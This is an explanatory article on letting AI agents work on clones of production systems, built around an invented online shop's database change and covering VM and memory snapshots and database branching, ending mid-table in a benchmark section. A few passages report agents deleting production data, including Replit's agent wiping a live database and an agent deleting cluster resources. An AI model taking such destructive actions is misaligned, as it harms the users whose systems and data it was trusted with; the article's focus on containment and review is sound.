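# Running AI agents against copies of production systems

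## What it means to give an agent a copy of production

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and calls software tools in a loop until it completes a task. Production is the live system that a company's customers use. Programmers use agents to write code, and the people who keep live systems running now use them too, for example to find out why a service is failing or to alter a database. A mistake in production can affect customers within seconds, so some teams have the agent work on a clone, a separate, writable copy of some or all of production made at a single moment. A person reviews the change the agent made to the clone, and the team then makes the same change to production.

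### An online shop and the change it needs

How hard production is to clone depends on what it consists of. The example throughout is an invented online shop. Its stack, meaning everything it needs to run, includes six services, which are separate programs that call one another over a network. Five handle the web pages, catalogue, shopping baskets, checkout and customer accounts. The sixth is a group of workers that do slow jobs in the background. When a customer pays, the checkout puts jobs on a queue for the workers, which send the confirmation email and book the delivery. A 500 GB PostgreSQL database holds the permanent records, and a cache keeps frequently used results in memory so that the database does not have to compute them again.

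Outside companies supply the rest. A payment provider charges the cards, and an email sender delivers the messages. The shop's own parts run in a rented cloud account, which engineers manage with Terraform, a tool for infrastructure as code. They write files that describe the servers, networks and settings they want, and Terraform makes the account match.

The shop has opened a second warehouse, and every order must now record which warehouse will ship it. The agent has to add a required column for this to the 200 GB orders table and build an index on the column, a sorted lookup structure that lets the database find one warehouse's orders without reading the whole table. The workers will fill in the warehouse for all the old orders, so the agent must also change their settings, such as how many jobs each worker handles at once.

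Each of these changes takes a few lines of code, and each could stop the shop from selling. PostgreSQL refuses to add a required column with no default value to a table that already has rows. The agent can instead add the column as optional, fill it in for the existing orders, and then make it required. If a program is still writing orders without a warehouse at that point, those orders fail. Building the index the ordinary way blocks every new order until the build finishes, but PostgreSQL also offers a slower build that lets orders through. On a developer's test database with a few thousand rows, both builds finish almost instantly, so the difference is easy to miss.

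### What agents do in live systems

Much of agents' work in production is diagnosis. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March. It investigates incidents on AWS, on other companies' clouds and on customers' own machines. AWS has since renamed it Ops Agent, and it now also reviews code changes before they go live. Some companies build their own agents. At AutoScout24, an online car marketplace, application developers have no direct access to the Kubernetes clusters, the groups of servers that run their services, so they had to go through the platform team for every puzzling error. *From Slack to Diagnosis* (Ben Ghezail, 2026) describes the debugging agent that the team built in response.

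An agent mostly needs to read to diagnose a problem, but the shop's task also requires it to write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes agents moving from read-only help to restarting jobs, deleting files and changing access rights. It also points out that an action suited to the state the agent saw may do harm by the time it takes effect, because other people and programs have changed the system in between. *Your agent will try to be helpful* (Coleman, 2026) warns that agents have on occasion deleted production.

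### The fluid.sh workflow

The developer aspectrr, in *Claude Code for Infrastructure*, a post of 4 February 2026 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, presented a tool called fluid.sh that confines the agent's trial and error to clones. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. aspectrr had found it a great help with software and wanted the same for servers, but did not want it logging in to production machines. For one of the machines that run the shop's workers, the workflow would go as follows:

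1. The tool clones the virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. If the physical host is short of memory or processor capacity, the tool asks a person first.
2. The agent logs in to the clone with a temporary certificate. It reads the workers' configuration, edits it, restarts the workers and tests their connections, while a person can watch the output of each command. The agent needs permission to install packages or reach the internet.
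3. When the new settings work, the agent writes an Ansible playbook. Ansible is a tool that carries out a written list of steps on whichever machines an engineer names.
4. A person reads the playbook and approves it.
5. Ansible runs the playbook on the production machine.

The February post says little about the approval of the playbook, but the project's later documentation puts a human review before anything touches production.

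With fluid.sh, nothing on the clone's disk ever goes back to the live system. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes an otherwise similar design in which changes can go back, and the operating system does the branching. Several branches start from one frozen state, and each stores only what the agent changes. The first branch to succeed can apply its changes to the original in a single step, which invalidates the other branches. Nothing can conflict because the original stays read-only in the meantime. But a shop cannot stop taking orders while an agent experiments, and copying the clone's database back over the real one would erase every order that had arrived since the clone was made. A playbook avoids this by repeating the change on the live system instead of copying the result.

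The drawback is that the playbook has to contain everything that made the clone work. One Hacker News commenter, chickensong, asked whether the agents "hack around inside the VM" and then write the playbook from memory, or make every change through Ansible from the start. If an agent edits six files by hand but records only five in the playbook, the playbook won't reproduce the working clone. Running it on a second, untouched clone would expose the omission before it reached production.

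The tool also supported less than its introduction suggested. The post mentions Kubernetes clusters, but aspectrr said in replies that fluid.sh so far supported only virtual machines under KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux, and that Kubernetes would come next. When asked what a production clone was, aspectrr gave the example of copying one of a company's thousands of virtual machines. The shop could clone a worker machine this way, but it could clone the database only if PostgreSQL ran on a virtual machine that the shop managed itself.

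### Clones, code sandboxes and staging environments

Another commenter, redrove, asked how this differed from sandboxing Claude Code on a virtual machine. A sandbox is an environment with limits that should keep actions inside it from affecting anything outside. In Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, the agent works on the project's folder but otherwise has its own file system and network inside a small virtual machine. Anything it installs disappears when the user removes the sandbox.

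The shop's project folder would contain the code of the six services and the Terraform files, but no orders. The agent could start an empty PostgreSQL database, add the warehouse column as required from the start, and see no error, because an empty table has no rows to break the rule. A clone of the real database would reject the same command immediately. *Code And Let Live*, an essay from the hosting company Fly.io, describes how people who use plain sandboxes work around this lack of data by setting up storage, caches and databases outside the sandbox, so that the agent has something realistic to connect to.

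A staging environment comes closer to production. It is a long-lived test version of the whole system, usually smaller than production, that a team shares. Sharing it is a problem when agents use it. In the aspectrr thread, xyzzy123 pointed out that once an organisation is big enough, breaking its development environment wastes the time of a lot of annoyed people, as breaking production does. xyzzy123 also wanted a "sandpit" where nobody is allowed to complain that something is broken, and thought it a reasonable place to let agents loose. thenewnewguy replied that a sandpit should be a personal environment, on the developer's own computer if possible. xyzzy123 agreed that local work is faster and safer but held that infrastructure work loses too much realism without real services to connect to.

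A clone can be as private as a code sandbox and have the contents of production, and some hosting companies make such copies routinely. Upsun's *Preview environments with production data* describes a service that copies a customer's code and production data into every preview environment, so that developers can experiment without risking the live site. Salesforce's *Clone On-Demand Sandboxes* explains how to clone a test instance of an online shop. The system takes a consistent snapshot of the database, files and configuration, allocates new computing power and storage, and restores the data there. It then changes the configuration and credentials so that the copy no longer depends on the original. The process typically takes 10 to 30 minutes. Changing the credentials is important because an exact copy of a server still holds the addresses and passwords of everything the original connects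 to.

### The dispute over cloning

Safety was aspectrr's main reason for not simply giving Claude Code more tools. The reason for cloning at all, aspectrr argued, was that language models write infrastructure code very well but are "bad at guessing how production systems work", so they need somewhere to run commands and try things before they write the code.

The research partly supports this. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reviews an earlier benchmark, IaC-Eval, in which models did much worse on hundreds of Terraform tasks than on standard Python ones. Many of their answers were valid Terraform but did not produce the required infrastructure. However, such benchmarks give the model an expert's written request, so they measure how well it turns a clear request into code, not how well it works out how an unfamiliar system behaves. Models have also improved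 a great deal since then.

aspectrr's argument survives that improvement, because part of the problem is missing information. However capable the model, the shop's Terraform files will not tell it that a forgotten script imports phone orders every night without naming a warehouse. The agent has to look somewhere else. JohnMakin, who disputed the claim about guessing from experience, noted that infrastructure tools already query the cloud provider about what is running, and that tools exist to import it into code. Queries of that kind would turn up the servers and their settings. They would probably miss the script. A clone would reveal it, though only if the clone included the script and ran long enough for it to start.

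The most awkward questions came from turtlebits, who asked whether the cloned application server would connect to the production database, and whether the tool would start the whole stack. If the agent clones the shop's checkout server, the copied configuration will contain the address and password of the real database. If the network allows the connection, test orders will be mixed with real ones, and the clone won't have protected production. If the network blocks it, the checkout won't work. The shop therefore has to clone the database too, then the queue and the cache, and still decide what the copied checkout should do about the payment provider. This problem matters a lot for the shop's task, but hardly at all for an engineer who wants to try a package upgrade on one machine.

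Others objected to the cost. verdverm, who works in infrastructure and uses agents extensively, called it wasteful to start cloud machines for agents to fumble in, on top of paying for the models. bluelightning2k and jaimex2 joked about ruinous cloud bills. None of the three gave an estimate. aspectrr had designed fluid.sh for companies' own hardware, where a clone uses spare capacity and adds no hourly bill. The objection therefore applies mainly to companies like the one in the example, which rent everything.

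Several experienced engineers saw no need for the tool because they would change the infrastructure code directly. JimDabell was already having Claude work on infrastructure code in temporary cloud accounts and on a local Kubernetes cluster. raw_anon_1111 would rebuild the system in another account, first generating code from the existing infrastructure if there was none, and let Claude "go wild" there with limited, temporary credentials. These engineers also give the agent a separate running system to experiment on, but they build it from code, whereas aspectrr copies it from a disk. The disagreement is largely about what each method leaves out. Terraform would give the shop a new database server with no orders on it, and would omit anything that someone had changed by hand and never written down.

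Some commenters did not use a copy. levkk let Claude Code run commands on a live cluster and found that it did well, while richstokes and peterldowns preferred to give their agents read-only access. An agent helped lfx a great deal in debugging a cluster but then deleted things it should have kept, and lfx had to rebuild the whole cluster the next day. lfx asked aspectrr for a read-only mode.

By mid-2026 aspectrr had renamed the project deer.sh and narrowed it to Elasticsearch, a search engine that many companies use for their logs, and the systems that feed data into it. The agent starts on the live servers, using a restricted login that accepts only a fixed list of read-only commands. To test a fix, it moves to a clone, which boots from a snapshot of a live machine's disk and by default has no network route to production. Many Elasticsearch installations receive their data through Kafka,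 a system that passes streams of messages between programs. deer.sh records messages from the production Kafka, removes personal details, and replays the messages inside the clone.

Connecting the clone to a local substitute that holds recorded data is a reasonable answer to turtlebits for this one kind of system. The shop would benefit less, because the documentation describes nothing comparable for a 500 GB PostgreSQL database on a separate server, and most of the risk in the shop's task lies in the orders table.

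## Copying servers and running processes

The clones in deer.sh boot from a snapshot of a live machine's disk. This is the simplest way to copy a server, and the workers' part of the warehouse task needs little more. Other tools also copy the memory, so programs on the clone continue from the point the originals had reached. Copying memory takes more work, and the copied programs behave as if they were the originals.

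### The disk, then the memory

Suppose one of the shop's worker machines has a 40 GB disk. Copying all of it would take minutes and use another 40 GB. With copy-on-write, the storage system freezes the disk's current blocks (the small pieces in which it stores data) and gives the clone a list of where they are. The clone reads the frozen blocks, and when a program on the clone changes one, the storage system writes the new version elsewhere and updates the clone's list. The production machine keeps its own list. If the agent only installs a package and edits some settings, the clone may need no more than a few hundred megabytes.

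The clone then boots from a disk in the state that a power cut would have left. It lacks any data that programs had not yet saved, their open connections, and any job a worker was halfway through. This hardly matters for the shop's task, because the agent has to restart the workers anyway to make them read their new settings. But if the agent has to find out why a worker has been stuck since Tuesday, the loss is a serious problem, because the worker will probably be healthy once the clone boots.

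To copy the stuck worker as it is, the team needs the memory too. Firecracker is an open-source program from AWS that runs very small virtual machines, and several agent sandboxes build on it. According to the documentation of Firecracker, a copy goes as follows:

1. The operator pauses the machine.
2. Firecracker writes one file with the contents of the memory and another with the state of the processors and simulated devices.
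3. The operator copies the disk, which Firecracker leaves to its users. The machine has to stay paused until then, or the disk and the memory will come from different moments.
4. The original resumes.
5. For each clone, Firecracker loads the two files, and the programs continue from their next instruction.

Loading is fast because Firecracker reads each page, a small fixed-size piece of memory, from the memory file only when a program first needs it. It stores changed pages separately. The operator therefore has to keep the memory file unaltered while any clone is using it. The file also contains every password and customer record that was in memory when it was saved, and Firecracker leaves encryption to the user.

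The pause is a drawback on a live server because no program on it can respond until the copy is finished. AWS avoids this in its Lambda MicroVMs service (InfoQ, 2026). The customer supplies a build file, AWS builds and starts the application, and new machines resume from a snapshot of it instead of booting. Because the snapshot comes from a fresh build, the shop would get a running checkout program with none of the state it had accumulated in production.

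### What each method keeps

Many companies run their services in containers, groups of processes that have their own files and network but share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A container starts from an image, a package of the program and the files it needs. Starting a second container from the same image is easy, but it reproduces the program only as the company released it. Any later changes are lost, including files edited by hand. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, note that an agent's session also loses its memory and terminal state. Docker can save a running container's files as a new image, which preserves the edits, but the programs still have to restart.

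CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves a running program and all the processes it has started. The checkpoint includes their memory, threads, open files and process numbers, but not the kernel or the rest of the machine. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its disadvantages for agents: CRIU writes all the memory to disk, restoring it requires special privileges, and each restored copy takes up its full amount of memory even where the copies are identical. Ang and colleagues add that CRIU is fragile with interactive sessions.

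A Firecracker snapshot includes the kernel and everything running on it, so there is no need to pick out the right processes. But it also saves a lot that has nothing to do with the task. Connections to other machines may not survive either method.

The fastest way to duplicate a process is the Unix `fork()` call. Parent and child share all their memory until one changes a page, so even a huge process forks almost instantly. However, `fork()` copies only the thread that called it, so the copy of a program with several threads, such as most servers, is likely to crash or hang.

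TimeTravelContainer, from the chip company Nvidia, extends the idea to a whole running container. It uses gVisor, a program that does the work of the Linux kernel as an ordinary process. gVisor keeps the records of threads and open files in its own memory, so TimeTravelContainer can copy them along with the container's processes, files and internal network. TimeTravelContainer needs neither administrator rights nor changes to the real kernel. But the container must already be running on gVisor, so the shop could not use it on a worker that runs on an ordinary server.

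### How long the copies take

Most of the published timings come from research on agents that try one approach, go back, and try another, dozens of times in one task. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built for such agents, found that a typical step changed about 12% of the agent process's memory and 0.005% of the files, so copying everything each time was mostly wasted work. The system stores files in layers. To make a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. It also forks the agent's process and keeps the frozen child as a template. To go back, it switches to the old layers and forks the template.

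Dong and colleagues compare the result with other methods:

| Method | Keeps files | Keeps running processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a second working folder) | yes | no | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copying the folder | yes | no | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Saving a Docker container and restarting it | yes | no | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | yes | no | 10–100 ms | 0.01–1 s |
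| Firecracker snapshot | no | yes | 0.2–2 s | 120–700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | yes | yes | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | yes | yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | yes | yes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

The "no" for Firecracker's files means that users must copy the disk themselves. CubeSandbox and E2B are agent sandboxes that snapshot whole virtual machines. The figures for CubeSandbox, E2B and DeltaBox are averages that Dong and colleagues measured by replaying an agent's searches for fixes to real bugs on a 96-core server with fast solid-state storage. Each search made about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. In the same test, CRIU combined with file copying took 568 ms to save and 610 ms to restore.

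DeltaBox makes its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the language model, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them. In twelve replayed searches, it added 1–2% to the time the model and the commands took, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox added 74–104%. Those savings are large for an agent that backtracks after almost every step, but an agent that needs four fresh starts in an afternoon would not notice them.

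DeltaBox is also fast because it copies less. Its branches share one kernel, and it doesn't checkpoint files outside the folder the agent is working on. The 1.9 ms restore applies only if the agent's process had a single thread when DeltaBox forked it. Otherwise, DeltaBox uses CRIU, which took 9.3 ms. The shop's agent edits system settings and restarts background services, so a snapshot of the whole machine would suit it better than DeltaBox.

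Guo and colleagues tested TimeTravelContainer on much heavier programs, including Innovus, a commercial tool for laying out chips, on servers with 52 cores and 755 GB of memory. With a mid-sized chip design, saving the session, starting a second Innovus and loading the session took 86.5 seconds, while forking the container took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Six copies of the larger session used 14 GB of memory right after the fork, compared with 50 GB for six separately loaded sessions. After each copy had done some work, the totals were 41 GB and 62 GB. The tests compared forking with Innovus's own save function, so they don't show how it would perform against CRIU or Firecracker.

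*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests closest to the shop's kind of work. Planarian combines CRIU with snapshots from ZFS, a copy-on-write file system. CRIU can skip memory pages that haven't changed since its last checkpoint, but after a restore it has to save every page again. One reason is that the kernel marks changed pages, and restoring a process marks every page. Planarian clears the marks before the restored process runs. It also adjusts the checkpoint's recorded time, because CRIU would otherwise treat the checkpoint as belonging to a different process. With 8 GB of memory in use, the first checkpoint after a rollback was 11 times as fast as with plain CRIU.

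On a 24-core server, Guo and colleagues replayed nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every command. Planarian added about 1% to the completion time, and full snapshots of the container added 20%. On sixteen software build and configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3% and full snapshots added 59%. The full snapshots used a file system without copy-on-write, so some of Planarian's advantage comes from ZFS and would be available to anyone who switched to it.

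Ang and colleagues report preliminary results for a similar tool, Chkpt. It checkpointed a file system in 66 ms, whatever the file system's size, while saving 2 GB through a container took 11.21 seconds. For 1 GB of memory and files together, Chkpt took 1.46 seconds, and CRIU under the container program Podman took 8.84 seconds. Here too, memory is the slow part, because a file system can share unchanged blocks between copies with very little work, whereas a checkpoint that has to outlast its process must write the memory somewhere.

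These research systems all copy a sandbox in which the agent is already working, not an ordinary production server. A team could still use a disk snapshot to copy the worker machine from production, then use fast checkpoints inside the clone for the agent's trial and error.

### Undoing files while programs keep running

When an agent goes back to an earlier state, the running programs have to go back too. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source coding agents, undo file edits with the version-control program Git. Dong and colleagues point out that the running processes then no longer match the files.

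Suppose the agent raises the number of jobs per worker from 10 to 50, restarts the workers on the clone, and sees the database slow down. The agent then undoes the edit. The settings file contains 10 again, but the workers read it only when they start, so they still take 50 jobs each. If the agent now tests the new warehouse index, the test runs under the heavier load, and the agent may reject a good index as a result. Restoring only the processes causes the opposite problem, because a restored program may rely on files that have since changed or disappeared.

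Undoing an edit to a file and then restarting every program that reads it is a simple fix for the shop's workers. It doesn't work if a program has built up something valuable in memory. One alternative is to start again from clean files and repeat every command up to the chosen point. When Dong and colleagues did this, a restore took 14.2 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent restarting the agent's program and repeating its commands.

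DeltaBox and Planarian instead save files and processes together. Planarian freezes every process in the container, takes a CRIU checkpoint of the processes and a ZFS snapshot of the files, and then lets the processes continue. It accepts the pair as a restore point only if both parts succeeded. DeltaBox puts the old files back before it lets the restored process run. It restores nothing outside the sandbox, so rows the agent wrote to a database on another server stay there.

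### When the copy is too exact

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, pointed out that two clones of one memory snapshot are identical down to the contents of the processor's registers. Much software relies on being unique, and copying it breaks that assumption in several ways.

**Names and addresses.** A cloned worker has the same host name and network address as the original. If both are on the same network, replies meant for one may reach the other, and the monitoring system may mix up their logs. With a disk clone, the usual fix is to assign a new name and address before the first boot. Most Linux systems also keep a permanent machine ID in a file, and emptying it before the first boot makes the system generate a new ID.

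A clone restored from memory is already using its old network address. Firecracker's *Network Connectivity for Clones* describes how to keep that address. The operator gives each clone a private network on the host, and translation rules replace the address with a unique one as traffic leaves. In a test with 1,000 virtual machines, 100 of them active, this added 10 to 20 microseconds to the response time. Hyper, an open-source manager for Firecracker machines, deliberately uses identical inner addresses for every clone. Even duplicate hardware addresses cause no problems there, since each clone is alone on its network. Keeping the old address suits a test copy well because the address still matches the software's configuration files.

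**Random numbers and identifiers.** Linux produces random numbers from a store of unpredictable data, and a memory snapshot copies the store. Clones therefore start with the same store and diverge as the kernel mixes in new data, such as the timing of events. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* leaves open whether they diverge enough to be secure, particularly just after they resume. Programs use random numbers for encryption keys, login tokens and UUIDs, which are long identifiers meant never to repeat. Brooker notes that many systems use UUIDs as database keys and to label requests. If two clones of the checkout shared a test database, they could give different orders the same key.

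The main fix is a signal from the virtualization software. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit number that changes whenever someone clones a virtual machine or restores it to an earlier state, but stays the same through an ordinary restart. Since version 5.18, Linux has reseeded its random number generator when this number changes. Programs can still briefly draw random numbers before the reseeding happens, so since version 6.8 the kernel has also sent a notification when it finishes, which programs can wait for.

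Reseeding the kernel doesn't help a program that has its own random-number generator, or one that created its identifier before the snapshot. Chalios (2022) raised this problem in *#snapsafe*, a talk to Linux developers, and it has no general solution. AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends creating identifiers and secrets only in code that the service calls after a clone has started, and using libraries that take their randomness from the kernel. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for machines that start from snapshots. These measures are practical for new software, but with an old server that nobody wants to rewrite, restarting the affected programs is usually easier.

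This problem affects disk clones much less, because their programs start fresh. But some Linux systems save a random seed file on disk for the next boot, and Firecracker recommends deleting that file before taking a snapshot.

**Clocks, sessions and leases.** A machine restored by Firecracker resumes with its clock set to the time of the snapshot. If the team takes a snapshot at noon and restores it at three, programs on the clone will stamp new orders with the wrong time until someone corrects the clock. Once the clock is right, login sessions and temporary passwords in memory may have expired. Network connections open at noon are usually lost too. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends reconnecting in application code that runs each time a machine resumes.

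Leases are harder to repair. A lease is a temporary claim, for example on a job in the queue, that expires unless its holder renews it. A worker may have claimed a job to book a delivery one second before the snapshot. The original worker books the delivery. Three hours later, the clone resumes at the next instruction with a claim that still looks fresh, and it books the delivery again if it can reach the delivery company. The safe procedure is to keep the clone off the network while the team sets the clock, discards old claims and replaces the credentials. Firecracker makes this possible by loading clones paused by default. Restarting the workers would also clear the old claims from their memory, but if the team copied that memory to study a stuck worker, a restart would destroy the evidence.

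**Scheduled jobs.** Servers run scheduled jobs such as backups, reports and reminder emails. AWS lists background programs and scheduled jobs among the things a memory snapshot captures, and they continue when the clone resumes. On a disk clone, the scheduler starts during boot. Some schedulers then run any jobs they missed while the machine was off, so a clone of yesterday's disk may start last night's jobs within a minute of booting.

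The usual fix is to switch off the scheduler on the clone's disk before the first boot or, for a memory clone, to stop it before opening the network. For the shop, that would also stop the forgotten script that imports phone orders without a warehouse, which is one of the things the agent most needs to discover. It is better to have the agent list the scheduled jobs while the scheduler is off, then run them one at a time against a cloned database.

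## Copying the database and the customer data in it

The cloned workers and checkout need a database. The shop can connect them to the live database, a read-only replica, a database of invented data, a full copy, or a database branch, which is a writable copy-on-write clone. The choice determines how much of the warehouse task the agent can test, what it can break, and whose personal details it can read.

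### What each kind of database allows

An agent working on the live database can test everything, but its mistakes affect real data and customers. Even if it never writes a test order, it can hold up real orders by locking a table. To add even an optional column, PostgreSQL needs a brief exclusive lock on the orders table. If a long sales report is reading the table at the time, the agent's command waits for the report, and every new order waits behind the agent's command. Wrapping the experiment in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo together, doesn't prevent this, because the transaction keeps the lock until it ends. An agent with the rights to change the table can also delete the data, as Replit's coding agent did to a customer's live database in July 2025.

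A replica is a second server that receives every change from the live database and answers only reads. It works well for diagnosis, since the agent can count last month's phone orders or check which queries read the whole orders table. But the agent can't add the column or build the index there, and the cloned checkout would fail at its first order. A long query on a replica can also affect production. If the agent's query runs for an hour, the replica must either postpone incoming changes or cancel the query. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes the live server keep the old row versions the query needs, but then the live tables grow. The agent should therefore have a replica that serves no customers, though it will still see all the customers' data.

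Invented data exposes no real customer's information. It is good enough for checking that the new checkout records a warehouse and that the workers fill in missing warehouses, and a script can generate 200 GB of orders to time the index build. But invented data contains only the peculiarities its author thought of. If the author forgot about the script that imports phone orders, the data won't include any.

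With a full copy, the agent can run the whole change on all the real data without putting live orders at risk. Restoring the copy from last night's backup puts no load on the live server, though it may take hours and needs another 500 GB. The copy also creates a privacy risk, because the shop now has a second set of all its customers' names and addresses, often on a server with weaker protection.

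A database branch has the same contents and privacy problem as a full copy, but it takes seconds or minutes to create and uses little space at first. Depending on the design, it may share disks or processors with production, so a heavy test could slow real orders. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) lists data separation and protection against such slowdowns among the main requirements for branches that agents use.

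### One shared database or one for each agent

Giving every developer a separate database is old advice that few teams followed. According to Databricks' *Enabling Evolutionary Database Development* (2026), realistic copies were too expensive and took too much of database administrators' time, so teams used shared staging databases, small in-memory substitutes and mock components instead. Xata, which sells database clones for each agent run, argues that one shared database cannot safely support as many simultaneous changes as coding agents make.

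Both companies sell a solution to this problem, but it can clearly arise in the shop. Suppose one agent makes the warehouse column required in the shared database while another is testing a discount code with the old checkout. PostgreSQL rejects the second agent's test orders because they have no warehouse, and the agent may spend an hour looking for the fault in the discount code.

Separate databases have a drawback too, because two changes can each pass on their own branch but fail together. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen even when the changes affect different rows, since together they may break a rule that neither breaks alone. The remedy is to run all the approved changes on one fresh branch, in the order planned for production.

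The number of branches the shop would need depends on how its agents work. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents on Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. The paper gives these figures in one sentence, without the period or the counting method, so they are weak evidence for the exact ratios. The pattern does fit how agents work, since they can keep trying changes and undoing them without tiring.

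SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the share of new Neon databases created by agents rose from 0.1% to 80% in two years. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) puts the agents' share of testing and development environments at 97%. Databricks, which owns Neon, linked the shift to people building apps by describing them to an AI, so many of these databases probably started empty rather than as copies of a live system.

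A more useful figure for planning storage is the average number of branches per project, which is about ten on Databricks' Lakebase service, according to the company's *How Agentic Software Development Will Change Databases*. Some projects have chains of branches more than 500 deep.

### How a database branches

The designs track the shared data in different layers of the database. The choice of layer affects how fast a branch starts, how fast it runs queries, and how closely it behaves like the shop's PostgreSQL.

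The least intrusive method branches the disk blocks under the database without changing the database program, using the same copy-on-write lists as a disk clone of a server. The branch starts in the state that a power cut would have left, which PostgreSQL can recover from. PostgreSQL records each change in a write-ahead log before it changes a data file. After a crash it repeats the logged changes, and a new branch does the same when it first starts. The snapshot only has to capture the log and the data files at the same moment.

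Tiger and Xata offer this as a service, with the blocks spread over many storage machines. Creating the list of shared blocks is quick, but the service must then start a PostgreSQL server for the branch, which takes much longer. Blocks are typically 4 to 64 KB, so changing one short order can make the system copy 64 KB.

PostgreSQL 18 can do something similar without a special service. When it copies a database, the clone can share file blocks with the original on file systems that support this, such as XFS and Btrfs. The clone has to be on the same PostgreSQL installation as the original, and nobody else can be connected to the original during the copying. Gou and colleagues call this effectively an offline operation. The shop can't disconnect its checkout for every branch, but it could restore a backup to a separate server, leave that copy unused, and clone it whenever an agent needs a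 branch.

Neon makes PostgreSQL's write-ahead log the main record of the database. Its PostgreSQL servers send the log to a separate storage service, which builds data pages from it on request. Every log entry has a position, so Neon creates a branch by recording the position where it leaves its parent. When an agent reads an order on the branch, the storage service takes the last stored version of the page containing that order, applies the parent's changes up to the branching position, and then the branch's own changes.

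This allows a branch to start from a past state of the database. If a bad import damaged the orders at 14:05, the agent can have a branch from 14:04, as long as Neon still has the log for that time. However, a page nobody has read recently takes longer to fetch, because the service may have to replay many log entries and send the page over a network. Neon must also keep the old log for as long as any branch depends on it, so one forgotten branch can use a lot of storage. As with Tiger and Xata, each active branch has its own database server.

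**A tree of hashes.** Dolt works like Git. It divides each table into chunks and names each chunk by its hash, a short code computed from the contents. The chunks form a tree in which each higher chunk holds the hashes of the chunks below it, and a single hash at the top identifies the entire database. A new branch is just a new pointer to that top hash. When the agent changes an order, Dolt writes a new version of the chunk containing it and of each chunk on the path to the top. The two branches still share all other chunks.

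The hashes also make comparison fast. If a chunk has the same hash in both branches, everything below it is identical and Dolt can skip it. Of the production systems Ang and colleagues surveyed, only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches. The shop has little use for merging, because it will repeat the approved change on the live database. But a list of every row that differs would be very useful to the person reviewing the agent's work, who would see at once if the agent had changed 12 prices along with the warehouses.

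Dolt's drawback for the shop is that it isn't PostgreSQL. Dolt accepts MySQL's version of SQL, and a sister product, Doltgres, accepts PostgreSQL's, but both store data and run queries in their own way. The main risk in the warehouse task is that an ordinary index build blocks new orders, and a test on Doltgres wouldn't establish how PostgreSQL behaves. A branch on Neon, Xata, Tiger or PostgreSQL 18 runs PostgreSQL's own code.

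### When branches save storage

The saving is easy to estimate. Let *S* be the size of the database in gigabytes, *n* the number of copies, and *f* the fraction of the database that each copy changes. Production and *n* full copies need *S*(1 + *n*) gigabytes. Production and *n* branches need *S*(1 + *nf*), because each branch stores only its changes. For the shop's 500 GB database with 20 copies that each change 2%:

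- full copies need 500 × (1 + 20) = 10,500 GB
- branches need 500 × (1 + 20 × 0.02) = 700 GB

The second figure applies only if the branches can share production's storage. If the shop has to restore a separate copy to branch from, as with PostgreSQL 18's cloning, it needs another 500 GB, or 1,200 GB in total.

The warehouse task changes far more than 2% of the database. When PostgreSQL updates a row, it writes a new version and marks the old one as out of date. Filling in the warehouse for every old order therefore changes every page of the 200 GB orders table, even though the new value takes only a few bytes per row. If the agent works in batches and PostgreSQL reuses the space of the old versions between them, each branch stores about 200 GB of changed pages, so *f* is 0.4 and 20 branches need 4,500 GB. If the agent updates the whole table in one command, the new versions take up another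 200 GB, so *f* is 0.8 and the total is 8,500 GB, which removes most of the expected saving. In both cases, the branches still share the 300 GB of untouched data.

The agent can recover much of it by branching in two stages. It fills in the warehouses once, on a parent branch, and makes the 20 experimental branches from that. If each experiment changes another 2%, the total is 900 to 1,100 GB. This works for tests of the index and the checkout, but it doesn't help if the agent wants to compare 20 ways of filling in the column.

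Avoiding the rewrite would be better still. When a new column has a constant default value, PostgreSQL stores the value once and doesn't rewrite the existing rows. If all the old orders could have the same warehouse, the agent could add the required column in one quick step, using hardly any storage. The team would have to remove the default afterwards, or orders from the phone script would silently get that warehouse too.

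### BranchBench

Ang and colleagues, at Columbia University, built the benchmark BranchBench to measure how well databases cope with agents that branch all the time. In each step, a worker creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The data imitates a wholesaler with warehouses, customers and orders. There are five workloads:

- **Software development.** Five workers take 20 steps each. In a typical step, a worker adds a column to the customer table, fills it in and runs two test queries, so this is the closest workload to the shop's task.
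- **Failure reproduction.** One worker takes ten steps. In each, it replays recorded changes on a fresh branch to find the one that caused an error, then deletes the branch.
- **Data cleaning.** Ten workers take 20 steps each, trying different repairs for faulty records and comparing the results across branches.
- **Tree search.** Ten workers take 100 steps each, extending the most promising branches up to 25 levels deep. The example is choosing a warehouse for each waiting order at the lowest total cost.
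- **Simulation.** A thousand workers each create one branch at the same time, make 50 changes to imitate future sales, measure the outcome and delete the branch.

Each system had two hours per workload. In the table, a number is how many steps the system completed.

| System | Software development (100 steps) | Failure reproduction (10) | Data cleaning (200) | Tree search (1,000) | Simulation (1,000) |
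|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 25 | all | 26 | 33 | 348 |
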